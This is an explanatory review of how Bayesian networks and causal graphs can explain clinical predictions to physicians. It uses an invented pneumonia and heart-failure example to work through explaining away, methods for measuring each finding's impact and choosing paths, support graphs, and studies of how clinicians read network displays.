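# Causal Graphs and Bayesian Networks as Explanations for Clinicians

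## What a causal graph and a Bayesian network are

Clinical decision support software estimates things a physician cannot see directly, such as the probability that a patient has pneumonia or will develop sepsis, a life-threatening failure of the organs during an infection. The output is often a single number. A physician might want to know which facts about the patient influenced the number, through what process, and what would change it. A Bayesian network, a type of statistical model that dates from the 1980s, can in principle provide all three, because it combines a diagram of causes and effects with the probabilities needed to calculate the number.

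Physicians wanted such answers long before current AI. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, cite an experiment from the MYCIN project, which built one of the first medical expert systems. Physicians in the experiment were very reluctant to take a machine's advice if they could not understand how it had reached it. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto and asked them to imagine an alarm that contradicted their own impression of a patient. All ten wanted to see the clinically relevant variables behind the prediction. When time was short, they valued a list of the important variables because it showed them what to look at next, and they had little use for a display of similar past patients. The clinicians were a convenience sample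 and already knew such tools.

A drawing of the model's reasoning would not answer every question clinicians have. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch hospital clinicians. They asked mostly about the model as a whole: which patients its developers had trained it on, how well it performs in terms that bear on a treatment decision, and when not to use it. Many also doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read the answers.

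### Arrows and probability tables

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B. For example, the graph "pneumonia → breathlessness" shows that pneumonia can make a patient breathless, but not how often, because it contains no numbers.

A Bayesian network adds the numbers. It is a graph without cycles, meaning that nobody can follow the arrows from a node and arrive back where they started. Each node is a variable, such as the presence or absence of pneumonia. The nodes with arrows into it are its parents, and the nodes its own arrows lead to are its children. Every node has a probability table, which gives the node's probabilities for every state of its parents. A node with no parents has only a prior probability, the figure that holds before anyone knows anything about the particular patient. Multiplying the right entry from each table gives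 the probability of any complete combination of values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

The entries can come from patient records, from the medical literature or from experts' judgement. Agard, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give a simple case: if 12 of 20 patients with both fever and a fast heart rate turn out to have sepsis, the table entry for that combination is 0.6. Their example also happens to show why a Bayesian network need not be a causal graph. In it, fever and heart rate are the parents and sepsis is the child. The arithmetic is sound, but fever does not cause sepsis. As Lacave and Díez put it, a link considered purely mathematically has no meaning of its own; it is causal only when there is a mechanism by which one variable influences the other. The networks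 below are all causal in this sense. (An arrow between two sentences of a language model's stated reasons is a different thing again.)

A finding is a variable whose value the physician knows for this patient, such as a symptom or a test result; the technical literature calls it "evidence". The target is the variable she wants predicted. The probability of the target once the findings are in is its posterior probability, and Bayes' theorem connects it to the prior:

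P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) / P(finding)

### A worked example

This example network and its probabilities are invented. It has three nodes: pneumonia → breathlessness ← heart failure. Pneumonia has a prior probability of 10% and heart failure 5%. The two are independent, so having one doesn't change the probability of having the other. The table for breathlessness needs four entries, one for each combination of pneumonia and heart failure being present or absent. Counting imaginary patients makes the calculation easy to follow, and using 4,000 of them makes every count a whole number.

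| Condition | Patients | Probability of breathlessness | Breathless patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither disease | 3,420 | 5% | 171 |
| Pneumonia only | 380 | 70% | 266 |
| Heart failure only | 180 | 80% | 144 |
| Both diseases | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| All | 4,000 | 15% | 600 |

So 15% of patients are breathless. Suppose the physician's patient is one of them. Of the 600 breathless patients, 285 (266 + 19) have pneumonia, so the patient's probability of pneumonia rises from 10% to 47.5%. The probability of heart failure also rises, from 5% to 27.2% (163 of 600).

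An echocardiogram now confirms heart failure. Of the 163 breathless patients with heart failure, 19 have pneumonia, so the probability of pneumonia drops from 47.5% to 11.7%, although nobody has examined the lungs. This effect is called explaining away, and it occurs when confirming one cause of a finding lowers the probability of another. Heart failure accounts for the breathlessness well enough to leave little reason to suspect pneumonia as well. If the echocardiogram had ruled out heart failure, the probability of pneumonia would have risen to 60.9% (266 of 437).

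A disease that has been explained away can still be present. The 11.7% probability of pneumonia is slightly above the 10% prior because patients with both diseases are breathless more often (95%) than patients with heart failure alone (80%). A physician who read "explained away" as "ruled out" would miss pneumonia in about one in nine of these patients.

Derks and de Waal (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks*, show the same effect in a well-known teaching network about breathlessness, where confirming tuberculosis lowers the probability of lung cancer. They distinguish three directions of inference. Predictive reasoning runs from cause to effect. In the invented network, learning that a patient has pneumonia raises the probability of breathlessness from 15% to 71%. Diagnostic reasoning runs from effect to cause, so learning that the patient is breathless raises the probability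 of pneumonia from 10% to 47.5%. Inter-causal reasoning runs between two causes of the same effect and typically results in explaining away.

### When one variable bears on another

Information in a Bayesian network can travel against the arrows, and two variables can become dependent or independent as new findings are added. Hennessy, Bugarín and Reiter (2020), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language*, consider this a distinctive difficulty in explaining these models, since a user who sees only the diagram may well expect influence to run one way and dependencies to stay the same. The rules are short, however, and depend on three basic connections.

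We can show them by adding three nodes, without any new probabilities. A swallowing disorder is a cause of pneumonia, because it lets food or fluid enter the lungs. Fever is a second effect of pneumonia, and ankle swelling is an effect of heart failure.

An example of a *chain* is swallowing disorder → pneumonia → breathlessness. Learning that a patient has a swallowing disorder makes breathlessness more probable, because it makes pneumonia more probable. Once a scan has established whether the patient has pneumonia, knowing about the swallowing disorder no longer changes the probability of breathlessness.

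In a *common cause* structure (fever ← pneumonia → breathlessness), pneumonia causes both symptoms. A patient with a fever is therefore more likely to be breathless, though neither symptom causes the other. Here too, once we know whether the patient has pneumonia, the fever no longer changes the probability of breathlessness.

Pneumonia → breathlessness ← heart failure is a *common effect*. When nothing is known about the patient's breathing, learning that the patient has heart failure doesn't change the probability of pneumonia. Of the 200 imaginary patients with heart failure, 20 have pneumonia, the same 10% as everyone else. Information passes between the two causes only when the physician learns about the breathlessness or something that results from it, which is the condition for explaining away.

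Longer paths combine these pieces. In a breathless patient whose heart nobody has examined, swollen ankles raise the probability of heart failure, which in turn lowers the probability of pneumonia. A clinician might wonder why ankles affect the pneumonia estimate. They do because heart failure is a common cause of swollen ankles and breathlessness, and breathlessness is a common effect of heart failure and pneumonia.

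The same rules show which variables matter directly to a target. Its Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. For pneumonia, the parent is the swallowing disorder, the children are fever and breathlessness, and the children's other parent is heart failure. If the physician knows all four, no other variable in the network can shift the probability of pneumonia, and the ankles become irrelevant. Heart failure is the least obvious member because it has no arrow to or from pneumonia. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, say such variables are included because they can explain the target away. An explanation that listed only the causes and effects of pneumonia would omit heart failure, which brought the probability of pneumonia down to 11.7%.

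### What there is to explain

Lacave and Díez sort explanations of Bayesian networks into three kinds, according to what they explain, and later authors have largely kept the scheme.

Explanation of the findings, also called explanation of the evidence, looks for the state of the unobserved variables that best accounts for what the physician has seen. Among the 600 breathless patients in the example, the largest group (44.3%) has pneumonia without heart failure, so that combination is the most probable explanation. The next largest group (28.5%) has neither disease. This method gives a diagnosis but doesn't show why that diagnosis is more probable than the alternatives. The explanation can also include irrelevant variables. When Derks and de Waal entered breathlessness into their teaching network, the most probable explanation was that the patient was a smoker with bronchitis, but it also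 had to specify the X-ray result and whether the patient had visited Asia. A method that keeps only the relevant variables returned bronchitis alone.

An explanation of the model describes the network's arrows, its probability tables and perhaps each link in a sentence, before the network is applied to any patient. It helps experts find errors while they build the network, and it can teach novices about the field. Hennessy and colleagues doubt that doctors at work are interested in the network's details.

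Explanation of the reasoning shows how the system got from this patient's findings to this posterior. Lacave and Díez also include why the system did not reach a conclusion the user expected, and what it would have concluded from different findings. This kind of explanation comes closest to answering the physician's three questions. In an example from Kyrimi and colleagues, a network estimates that a trauma patient's blood is 8.7 times more likely than the average trauma patient's to lose its ability to clot. When the doctor asks why, the system lists the findings that raised the estimate, including blood in the chest, a high-energy injury and a very low score for consciousness, and those that lowered it, such as the absence of a pelvic fracture. If the doctor wants more detail, it adds that these findings acted through tissue injury and tissue perfusion. These are intermediate variables,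 which are unobserved variables through which findings affect the target. To produce the list, a program needs some measure of each finding's impact, meaning how much the target's probabilities change when it removes that finding and keeps the others.

Derks and de Waal add a fourth kind, explanation of decisions, which concerns whether the user knows enough to act. One measure is the probability that the user would make the same decision after learning the value of an unknown variable. Suppose a physician treats for pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds 40%, so she would treat at 47.5%. If an echocardiogram ruled out heart failure, the probability of pneumonia would rise to 60.9% and she would still treat. If it confirmed heart failure, the probability would fall to 11.7% and she would not. Heart failure is absent in 72.8% of breathless patients, so there is a 27.2% chance that the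 test would change her decision. If she is wondering whether to wait for the echocardiogram, that figure may be more useful to her than any explanation of the 47.5%.

### The argument from sepsis

The medical case for these networks is easiest to state for sepsis. It develops quickly, its early signs are ambiguous, and laboratory results arrive at different times. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) also reports that many trainees find existing alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

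Agard and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks suit this setting for three reasons. First, the networks can calculate with whatever findings are available. In an invented example, the prior probability of sepsis is about 15%. Fever and a high lactate level raise it to 79% while other results are pending, and a high white cell count and C-reactive protein then raise it to 96%. Second, the networks express uncertainty as a probability that changes with each result. Third, they can represent the causal chains in which clinicians think, such as pneumonia provoking an inflammatory response, which lowers blood pressure. Agard and colleagues contrast this with SHAP, a method that scores how much each input pushed a prediction up or down, and ask what a clinician should make of a value of 0.12 for "age".

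The article is a perspective with no new data, and its example is weaker than its argument. In the example network, sepsis is the only parent of each of the four signs. Agard and colleagues point out that corticosteroids can also raise the white cell count, and that a network can account for such alternatives. But a Bayesian network can only account for causes that someone has included, and theirs has no node for corticosteroids, so it cannot attribute a raised count to them.

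The resemblance to clinical thinking also doesn't make the calculations easy to follow. Lacave and Díez argue that inferences in Bayesian networks are harder to explain than those of older expert systems, because the networks follow the rules of probability instead of imitating human reasoning.

In the best direct comparison, a causal network predicted about as well as boosted decision trees, a method with no causal structure. Valik, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm*, developed and tested a causal network called SepsisFinder on the records of 82,852 admissions to one Swedish hospital, and compared it with trees trained on the same sparse data. The two were equally good at ranking cases of sepsis above other patients (0.950 against 0.949 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The trees had the better overall balance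 between catching cases and avoiding false alarms, but the network gave its alarms somewhat earlier. When both were set to catch about 85% of cases, the network's median alarm came two hours before onset and the trees' came one hour before. Valik and colleagues describe the network as inherently explainable and easy to understand, but they did not show it to clinicians. Their explanation of a patient's risk score is a bar chart of each measurement's contribution, much like the charts that SHAP produces.

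Some evidence suggests that advice from such a network can improve care. Agard and colleagues cite a randomised trial of TREAT, a causal network for choosing antibiotics, in which 73% of patients on wards using it received appropriate initial treatment, against 64% on control wards. It is unclear from these figures whether the physicians followed the network's reasoning or just its recommendation. However, Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, reviewed 116 papers on medical networks and found that the networks were not widely used in clinical practice. The reasons included inadequate data, clinicians' resistance to new technology and a failure to demonstrate clinical impact.

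Sepsis care may also have more pressing needs than a view of the model's structure. According to *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026), clinicians can use these tools safely without detailed knowledge of how they work, provided they understand whether the stated risks match observed rates, what trade-offs an alarm threshold involves, and how many false alarms to expect. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (2026) suggests that the main obstacle may now be fitting alerts into ward routines. The claim that a causal network helps physicians follow and check a prediction is therefore a hypothesis about physicians, which accuracy figures cannot settle. Agard and colleagues themselves call for prospective studies, and ask whether an interactive graph, a display of contributing factors or something else would convince clinicians most.

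## Choosing which findings and paths to show

A physician could check the invented pneumonia network on paper because it has only three nodes. Clinical networks are larger. ALARM, a research prototype that interprets monitor readings during surgery, has 37 nodes and 46 arrows, and a patient can easily have a dozen findings. Software that explains such a network has to leave most of it out, and Hennessy and colleagues found no agreement on what it should keep. But Kyrimi and colleagues describe four steps that most methods share. The program measures each finding's impact on the target, sets a threshold below which it ignores a finding, sorts the remaining findings into those that support the prediction and those that conflict with it, and chooses which paths through the network to show.

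An explanation can omit any finding that has no open path to the diagnosis, and this can be checked before measuring any finding's influence. For example, once the physician has confirmed heart failure, swollen ankles have no open path to pneumonia, so omitting them does not change the probability of pneumonia. In *Trail-Weighted Influence Scores for Approximate Outcome Prediction in Bayesian Networks*, Rajput and Kumar (2026) drew random sets of 14 findings in the ALARM network. On average, only about eight had an open path to the target, so about six could be omitted.

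### Measuring each finding's impact

Most later methods borrow from INSITE, a program from the early 1990s. Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, designed it for users whom a result has surprised and who want to know which findings produced it. INSITE removes one finding, keeps the others, recalculates the target and measures how far the new result lies from the original. For a finding e, the full set of findings E and the target T:

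Impact(e) = D( P(T | E), P(T | E without e) )

For the distance D, INSITE uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It sums over the target's states t:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(t) × log( P(t) / Q(t) )

The breathless patient with confirmed heart failure has an 11.7% probability of pneumonia. If the program removes the heart failure finding, the probability goes back up to 47.5%, a divergence of 0.30 (using natural logarithms, as for all divergences below). If it removes breathlessness instead, the probability falls to 10%, because heart failure affects the probability of pneumonia only when the breathlessness is known. That divergence is only 0.0015.

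Kyrimi and colleagues also remove one finding at a time, but they measure the change with the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √( ½ × Σ (√P(t) − √Q(t))² )

For heart failure, the square roots of the two probabilities that pneumonia is present are 0.341 and 0.689, and those for pneumonia being absent are 0.940 and 0.725. The distance is √(½ × (0.348² + 0.215²)), or about 0.29, compared with about 0.02 for breathlessness.

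Kyrimi and Marsh's *A Progressive Explanation of Inference in 'Hybrid' Bayesian Networks* describes an earlier version of the method, which used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The method now uses the Hellinger distance, partly because the divergence is undefined when the second distribution gives a state zero probability. This matters less than it might seem, since a state that is impossible given some of the findings stays impossible when the program adds the rest, and the usual convention counts that term as zero. A more practical advantage of the Hellinger distance is that it always lies between 0 and 1. Both measures give more weight to changes near certainty. For example, the Hellinger distance is 0.012 for a move from 90% to 91%, but 0.007 for a move from 50% to 51%.

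BANTER, a program for teaching diagnosis, works the other way round. Haddawy, Jacobson and Kahn (1997), in *BANTER*, clear all the findings from the network, enter each one alone and compare the result with the prior. For each state h of the target, the program computes

I(h; e) = log( P(h | e) / P(h) )

and the finding's impact is the sum of these values with their signs ignored. In one example, a user enters about a dozen facts about a 41-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Before any of them, the probability of gallstones is 12.8%. BANTER picks out two: guarding (tensed abdominal muscles), which alone would raise the probability to 17.5%, and her age, which alone would raise it to 17.2%. With everything entered, it is 22.7%.

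In the pneumonia example, BANTER almost reverses INSITE's ranking. Breathlessness alone raises the probability of pneumonia from 10% to 47.5%, an impact of 2.10. Heart failure alone leaves it at 10%, an impact of zero. The explanation would therefore list breathlessness as raising the probability to 47.5%, then report a final probability of 11.7% without mentioning heart failure, which lowered it.

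Weight of evidence is a third measure, which the statistician I. J. Good defined as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

W = log( P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease) )

Physicians may know likelihood ratios from diagnostic testing. Of the 400 imaginary patients with pneumonia, 285 (71%) are breathless, compared with 315 (8.75%) of the 3,600 without it. The likelihood ratio is about 8.1, and its natural logarithm is 2.10, the same figure as BANTER's. The two measures always agree in size when the target has two states and each finding is entered alone.

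Weights of evidence add up, but each finding's weight depends on the order of entry. Suppose the physician enters breathlessness first, for a weight of +2.10. Heart failure then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 0.15, for a weight of −1.93. If she enters heart failure first, its weight is zero, and breathlessness then gets only +0.17. The total is +0.17 either way, but a system that shows the weights as she types would give different explanations for the same patient depending on the order.

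| Measure | Breathlessness | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|
| INSITE: remove the finding, Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.0015 | 0.30 |
| Remove the finding, Hellinger distance | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| BANTER: the finding alone against the prior | 2.10 | 0 |
| Weight of evidence, breathlessness entered first | +2.10 | −1.93 |
| Weight of evidence, heart failure entered first | +0.17 | 0 |

The scales differ, so values can be compared only within a row. Haddawy and colleagues explain that removing a finding tests whether it is necessary for the result, while entering it alone tests whether it is sufficient. Removal is probably more useful to a physician who wants to know why this patient's probability is 11.7%, because it takes the patient's other findings into account.

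### Setting the threshold

A program could list every finding in order of impact, but that list can be long. It could also ask the user for a cut-off, but few physicians could say what Hellinger distance matters to them. INSITE users instead enter the smallest change in the target's probability that would matter to them, which is more natural, and the program converts it into a distance. They may have to reconsider that value for each new question, which is a lot to ask in an emergency.

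BANTER divides each finding's score by the largest score in its group (findings that agree with the overall change, or findings that disagree), then applies a fixed cut-off. The top finding in each group therefore always passes, however weak it is, and the program reports it as a strong influence.

Kyrimi and colleagues automate INSITE's question. Their program chooses a hypothetical probability G, part of the way back from the posterior to the prior:

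G = P(T | E) − α × ( P(T | E) − P(T) )

The threshold is the Hellinger distance from the posterior to G. The fraction α starts at 0.5 and falls in steps (0.45, 0.4, ..., 0.001) until at least half of the findings pass. In the example, the prior is 10% and the posterior is 11.7%, so with α at 0.5, G is 10.8% and the threshold is about 0.009. Breathlessness (0.02) and heart failure (0.29) both pass at this first threshold.

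The rule needs no input from the user, but its threshold depends on the *net* change in the target. When strong findings pull in opposite directions and nearly cancel out, as they do here, the net change is small, so the threshold is low and trivial findings pass it. If the findings cancelled out exactly, the threshold would be zero. Physicians may most need a short list when findings conflict in this way.

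### Supporting and conflicting findings

The next step is to compare directions. For each state of the target, the program checks whether adding the finding to the others moves the probability the same way as adding all the findings to the prior. INSITE did this for variables with two states, and Kyrimi and colleagues extended it to variables with more. They use five categories:

| Category | Direction of the finding's effect | Size of the effect |
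|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Same as the overall change, for every state | Larger than the effect of all the findings together |
| Consistent | Same as the overall change, for every state | No larger than the effect of all the findings together |
| Conflicting | Opposite to the overall change, for every state | Any |
| Mixed consistent | Same for some states, opposite for others | Larger on the states that agree |
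| Mixed conflicting | Same for some states, opposite for others | At least as large on the states that disagree |

A finding is dominant if removing it alone would change the estimate more than removing everything the doctor entered. This can happen when other findings push the estimate in the opposite direction. In one example, a trauma patient's risk of a clotting disorder is 11%, slightly above the average for trauma patients. The dominant findings are at least 500 ml of fluid before arrival, a low consciousness score and blood in the chest. Three others lower the estimate: a systolic blood pressure of 168, a lactate of 0.9 and the absence of a long bone fracture.

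Mixed effects arise when the target has several states. Haddawy and colleagues give an example with 16 possible diagnoses for a liver lesion seen on a scan, where the findings raise the probability of one cancer, hepatocellular carcinoma, from 13% to 99%. The patient has a single lesion, which makes metastases less likely but makes both that cancer and haemangioma, a benign growth, more likely. The findings together, however, nearly rule out haemangioma.

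For the breathless patient, the probability of pneumonia rises slightly overall, from 10% to 11.7%. Breathlessness supports the rise, since adding it to heart failure raises the probability from 10% to 11.7%. Heart failure conflicts with the rise, since adding it to breathlessness lowers the probability from 47.5% to 11.7%. A ranked list would show heart failure first, as conflicting, with an impact of 0.29, and then breathlessness, as supporting, with an impact of 0.02.

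The list is correct, but a physician could easily misread it. She might conclude that breathlessness hardly matters, when heart failure bears on pneumonia only because of it. She might also wonder why a heart condition should count against a lung infection. In the graph, pneumonia and heart failure both have arrows into breathlessness, so heart failure can account for the breathlessness and make pneumonia less likely. The choice of baseline could also confuse her. If she saw 47.5% before the echocardiogram, she has just watched the probability fall, but the explanation describes a rise.

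### What one-at-a-time tests miss

Removing findings one at a time fails when either of two findings is enough to produce the same result. Suppose a network turns on a "shock alert" whenever the patient has low blood pressure OR high lactate, and this patient has both. Removing either finding leaves the alert at 100% because the other is still present. Each finding therefore has an impact of zero, and the explanation mentions neither, although together they are the entire reason for the alert. The same problem occurs when an alert requires two conditions and the patient has neither, because adding only one would not turn it on.

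The automatic threshold cannot include findings with an impact of exactly zero, but it can help when findings only partly overlap. In an example from Haddawy and colleagues, a disease has a prior probability of 10%, either of two findings raises it to 80%, and both together raise it to 81%. They expect INSITE to flag neither finding. If these were the only findings, the rule from Kyrimi and colleagues would lower α to 0.01 and then include both. If there were others, half of the full list might pass before α fell that far, and the program would leave out the two most informative findings.

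BANTER finds both causes in these examples because it tests each alone. But it ignores context, which is why it missed heart failure. Kyrimi and colleagues give another example, in which a target has two causes. Testing one cause alone gives an impact of 0.14, whatever the state of the other. Removing that cause gives an impact of 0.11 when the other is present and 0.23 when it is absent.

BANTER can also rate a finding as influential but have no path to show for it, because it clears the other findings when it measures impact but restores them when it looks for paths. Suppose the target is breathlessness, and the physician has entered a swallowing disorder and confirmed pneumonia. The swallowing disorder alone makes breathlessness more likely, so BANTER could rate it as influential, but the confirmed pneumonia blocks the only path between them. Haddawy and colleagues think such cases are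 very unlikely in practice, because designers usually place the observable variables at the edges of a network.

The thorough solution is to remove findings in groups as well as one at a time. INSITE's design allows for this, but the number of groups doubles with each new finding. There are 16,383 possible groups of 14 findings and more than a million of 20. Kyrimi and colleagues chose not to search them, accepting that the program would miss some interactions. Running both kinds of single-finding test would need far less computation, at two recalculations per finding, and would catch every omission described here. Kyrimi and colleagues agree that combining the tests would be better under certain conditions, but they used only removal because it is closer to how people think about explanations.

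It is unclear how often this matters in real networks, but benchmarks offer some evidence. Rajput and Kumar ranked the findings in seven standard networks by INSITE's measure, kept the top half and checked how far the target's probabilities moved. In six networks, this ranking did better than the alternatives they tried. In the seventh, ALARM, a score based on paths did slightly better (average error 0.0102 against 0.0119, with 0.122 for a random half). INSITE's one-at-a-time removal therefore seems a reasonable default, at least for keeping the probability about right. The test used randomly chosen findings and no clinicians, so it cannot show whether the omitted half included anything a physician would want to see.

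### Choosing the paths

A list of findings does not show how each one affects the target variable. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, points out that SHAP has the same limitation. It can show that bronchitis matters to a prediction of breathlessness, but not whether bronchitis matters because it causes breathlessness directly or because it suggests smoking, which suggests lung cancer, which also causes breathlessness.

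To find the paths, a program starts at a finding and follows arrows in either direction, using only open connections, until it reaches the target. The number of paths can grow factorially with the number of variables, so BANTER ignores long paths (the default limit is seven) and shows at most five for each finding. If there are more than five, it keeps the strongest and breaks ties in favor of shorter paths.

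BANTER measures a finding's impact on each variable along a path and takes the smallest impact as the path's strength. A single variable that barely responds therefore makes the whole path weak, because little influence can pass through it. INSITE applies a similar test, eliminating a path if any variable on it barely changes. It then deletes arrows one by one to see how much each contributes. Rajput and Kumar instead multiply the strengths of the links, so long paths score lower than short ones. In six of the seven networks, their scores took more computing time to calculate than they saved, and ranking findings by a simpler statistic, their mutual information with the target, worked about as well. Computing paths is therefore worthwhile only if they help the reader.

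Kyrimi and colleagues start from the target's Markov blanket, the variables that bear on it directly, rather than searching for the best paths. They then discard variables whose values the physician already knows and variables that do not lie on an open path from an important finding. In the clotting network, this cuts 11 candidates to two, tissue injury and tissue perfusion. In the pneumonia network, if the physician knows about the breathlessness and swollen ankles but nobody has examined the heart, the method would show heart failure as the intermediate variable, which would help explain the swollen ankles. The method is fast, but it includes only variables close to the target, so the explanation omits most of the chain when a finding is many steps away.

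An explanation can also show two paths separately or together. Sevilla calculates the effect of each path and of the two combined. If the combined effect is close to the product of the separate effects, the program presents the paths as independent arguments. Otherwise, it presents them as a single joint argument.

The tolerance for treating findings as independent can determine whether an explanation includes explaining away. In the pneumonia example, Sevilla's formulas give breathlessness a strength of 0.66 in favour of pneumonia (on a logarithmic scale), heart failure a strength of zero, and the two together 0.17. The combined strength is 0.49 below the sum of the separate strengths, so with the tolerance of 0.5 that Sevilla used for ALARM, a program would treat the findings as independent and omit the explaining away. The 0.66 is far below the 2.10 that weight of evidence gives, because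 Sevilla's formula ignores how rare heart failure is.

This method must also limit its search. For ALARM, Sevilla allowed paths of up to seven steps and combinations of up to three paths. In 200 random queries, estimates built from the selected arguments differed from the network's answer by 8.6 percentage points on average, while the prior was off by 22.4 points. The estimates were off by more than 37 points in one query in twenty. The arguments usually get the direction of the change in probability right, but a physician could not use them to check the network's figure.

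### Support graphs

A support graph reorganises the whole network around one target, so that every arrow leads towards it. Timmer, Meyer and colleagues developed the method for legal cases (*A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, 2016), but it works for any network whose variables have two states.

The program begins with the target and adds the variables in its Markov blanket as supporters. It then looks for supporters of those variables in the same way. To avoid circular reasoning, it keeps a list of forbidden variables for each branch. When two causes share an effect, the program draws a shortcut between the causes and forbids the route through the effect, because a chain of ordinary inferences along that route would get explaining away wrong. (Heart failure makes breathlessness likely and breathlessness suggests pneumonia, but heart failure does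 not suggest pneumonia.)

When pneumonia is the target, the support graph for the six-node version of the invented network has arrows into pneumonia from the swallowing disorder, fever, breathlessness and heart failure, and an arrow from ankle swelling into heart failure. The program then removes everything that is not on a path from a finding. For the patient with breathlessness and confirmed heart failure, only those two findings and their arrows into pneumonia remain.

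The first phase does not depend on the patient, so a hospital could build the support graph once for each target and reuse it. In the worst case, a network with n variables produces a support graph with n × 2ⁿ nodes. If there is never more than one route between two variables, the support graph has exactly n nodes. Most clinical networks probably fall in between, and Timmer and colleagues expect the method to be fast when connections are sparse.

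The second phase turns the pruned graph into an argument and gives each conclusion a strength. The choice of strength measure can reverse the conclusion. Breathlessness and heart failure together have a likelihood ratio of 1.19 for pneumonia, which leads to the conclusion that the patient has it, but the posterior odds are 7.6 to 1 against, which leads to the opposite conclusion. Both measures are correct, since the findings make pneumonia slightly more likely than before but still unlikely. An explanation would need to make clear which measure it uses.

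Timmer and colleagues read each step as holding "because or despite" its premises. Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, object that the method does not separate the effects of the premises, so the reader cannot see which finding contributed most. A shortcut arrow from heart failure to pneumonia makes the route shorter but hides the fact that the two are connected only through breathlessness, so the original causal graph is clearer for showing explaining away.

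### A pilot study of INSITE

Suermondt and Cooper tested whether INSITE's selections helped potential users. Six anaesthesia residents and seven fourth-year medical students each assessed ten written cases, first unaided and then with ALARM's probabilities. In half of the cases, they could also ask INSITE which findings and chains of reasoning had contributed to the result. This produced 65 assessments with explanations and 65 without.

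Participants added a new wrong diagnosis in seven assessments without explanations and in one with them. A senior anaesthesiologist judged that their proposed actions had become more confident in 31 assessments with explanations and 19 without. Participants also rated ALARM's model as too simple more often when they could see its reasoning (24 against 14), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

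These results are encouraging, but the statistical tests treated the 130 assessments as independent when they came from only 13 people. The researchers had also chosen cases in which ALARM's most probable diagnosis was correct, so participants would have scored better if the explanations persuaded them to agree with it. The study therefore could not show whether the explanations would help participants notice a wrong diagnosis or make them more confident in it.

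## Drawing the network, and how clinicians read it

Most software for Bayesian networks, including Netica and GeNIe, draws each node as a box with a bar for every state and joins the boxes with arrows. Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, argue that this display does not make the reasoning clear. In the invented network, a physician could see that the probability of pneumonia is now 11.7%, but she would not see that heart failure had lowered it.

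Layout can help a little. If causes always sit above their effects, the invented network has the swallowing disorder at the top, pneumonia and heart failure in the middle, and fever, breathlessness and ankle swelling at the bottom. Every arrow then points down, and a physician who reasons from a symptom to a disease can see that she is moving against the arrows. Some diagnostic networks fit this pattern naturally, such as the one in *A Prototype of an Interactive Clinical Decision Support System with Counterfactual Explanations* (Liedeker and Cimiano, 2023), which has layers for risk factors, diseases and symptoms. The alternative is to arrange everything around the target, as a support graph does. This makes one question easier to follow, but the layout changes whenever the physician asks about a different disease, so she cannot learn where things are.

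### Colour, thickness and fading

Nyberg and colleagues use colour to show the direction and size of an effect. They measure a finding's contribution as the change in the target's probability, in percentage points, from adding the finding to everything else the user knows. A scale beside the network matches each range of values to a colour and a phrase, such as dark green and "greatly increases". Arrows get colours from the same scale. The researchers calculate an arrow's contribution by comparing the finding's effect with and without the arrow.

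In the test network, visiting a beach and using a sunscreen both affect the risk of a made-up skin condition, and people who visit the beach are more likely to use the sunscreen. Learning that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of the condition by 28 points through two paths. Sunscreen use suggests a visit to the beach, which raises the probability by 32 points, while the sunscreen's direct effect lowers it by 4. The display colours the arrows on the beach path dark green, and an animation highlights them one at a time, starting from the sunscreen. The animation is useful here because the first arrow on that path points from the beach to the sunscreen, against the direction of the reasoning.

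When findings interact, Nyberg and colleagues show the effect in stages. In the invented network, breathlessness alone would raise the probability of pneumonia by 37.5 percentage points, but by only 1.7 once the user adds heart failure. Showing both stages could keep a physician from concluding that breathlessness hardly matters.

A scale in percentage points works less well for rare diseases. A finding that raises a probability from 0.1% to 1% has made the disease ten times as likely, yet it would get one of the palest colours. The same colour can also have opposite meanings in different systems. Nyberg and colleagues use green for "more probable", even when the target is a disease. In *Bayesian Networks in Medicine*, Bolt, Berghuis and colleagues (2024) work on a network for endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb) and use green for findings favourable to the patient and red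 for unfavourable ones. A clinician who used both systems would have to remember that green means a higher risk in one and a lower risk in the other.

An arrow's thickness can represent several kinds of strength, so any display that varies it needs a legend. In the invented network, pneumonia raises the probability of breathlessness from 5% to 70% in a patient without heart failure, and from 80% to 95% in a patient with it. A single width cannot represent both effects. If the width instead represents how much the breathlessness contributes to this patient's pneumonia estimate, the arrow is thick before the echocardiogram and very thin afterwards. Statisticians sometimes use width to show how strong the statistical evidence is that an arrow belongs in the network, as Nyberg and colleagues do in an appendix, where they draw a network of their own experimental variables.

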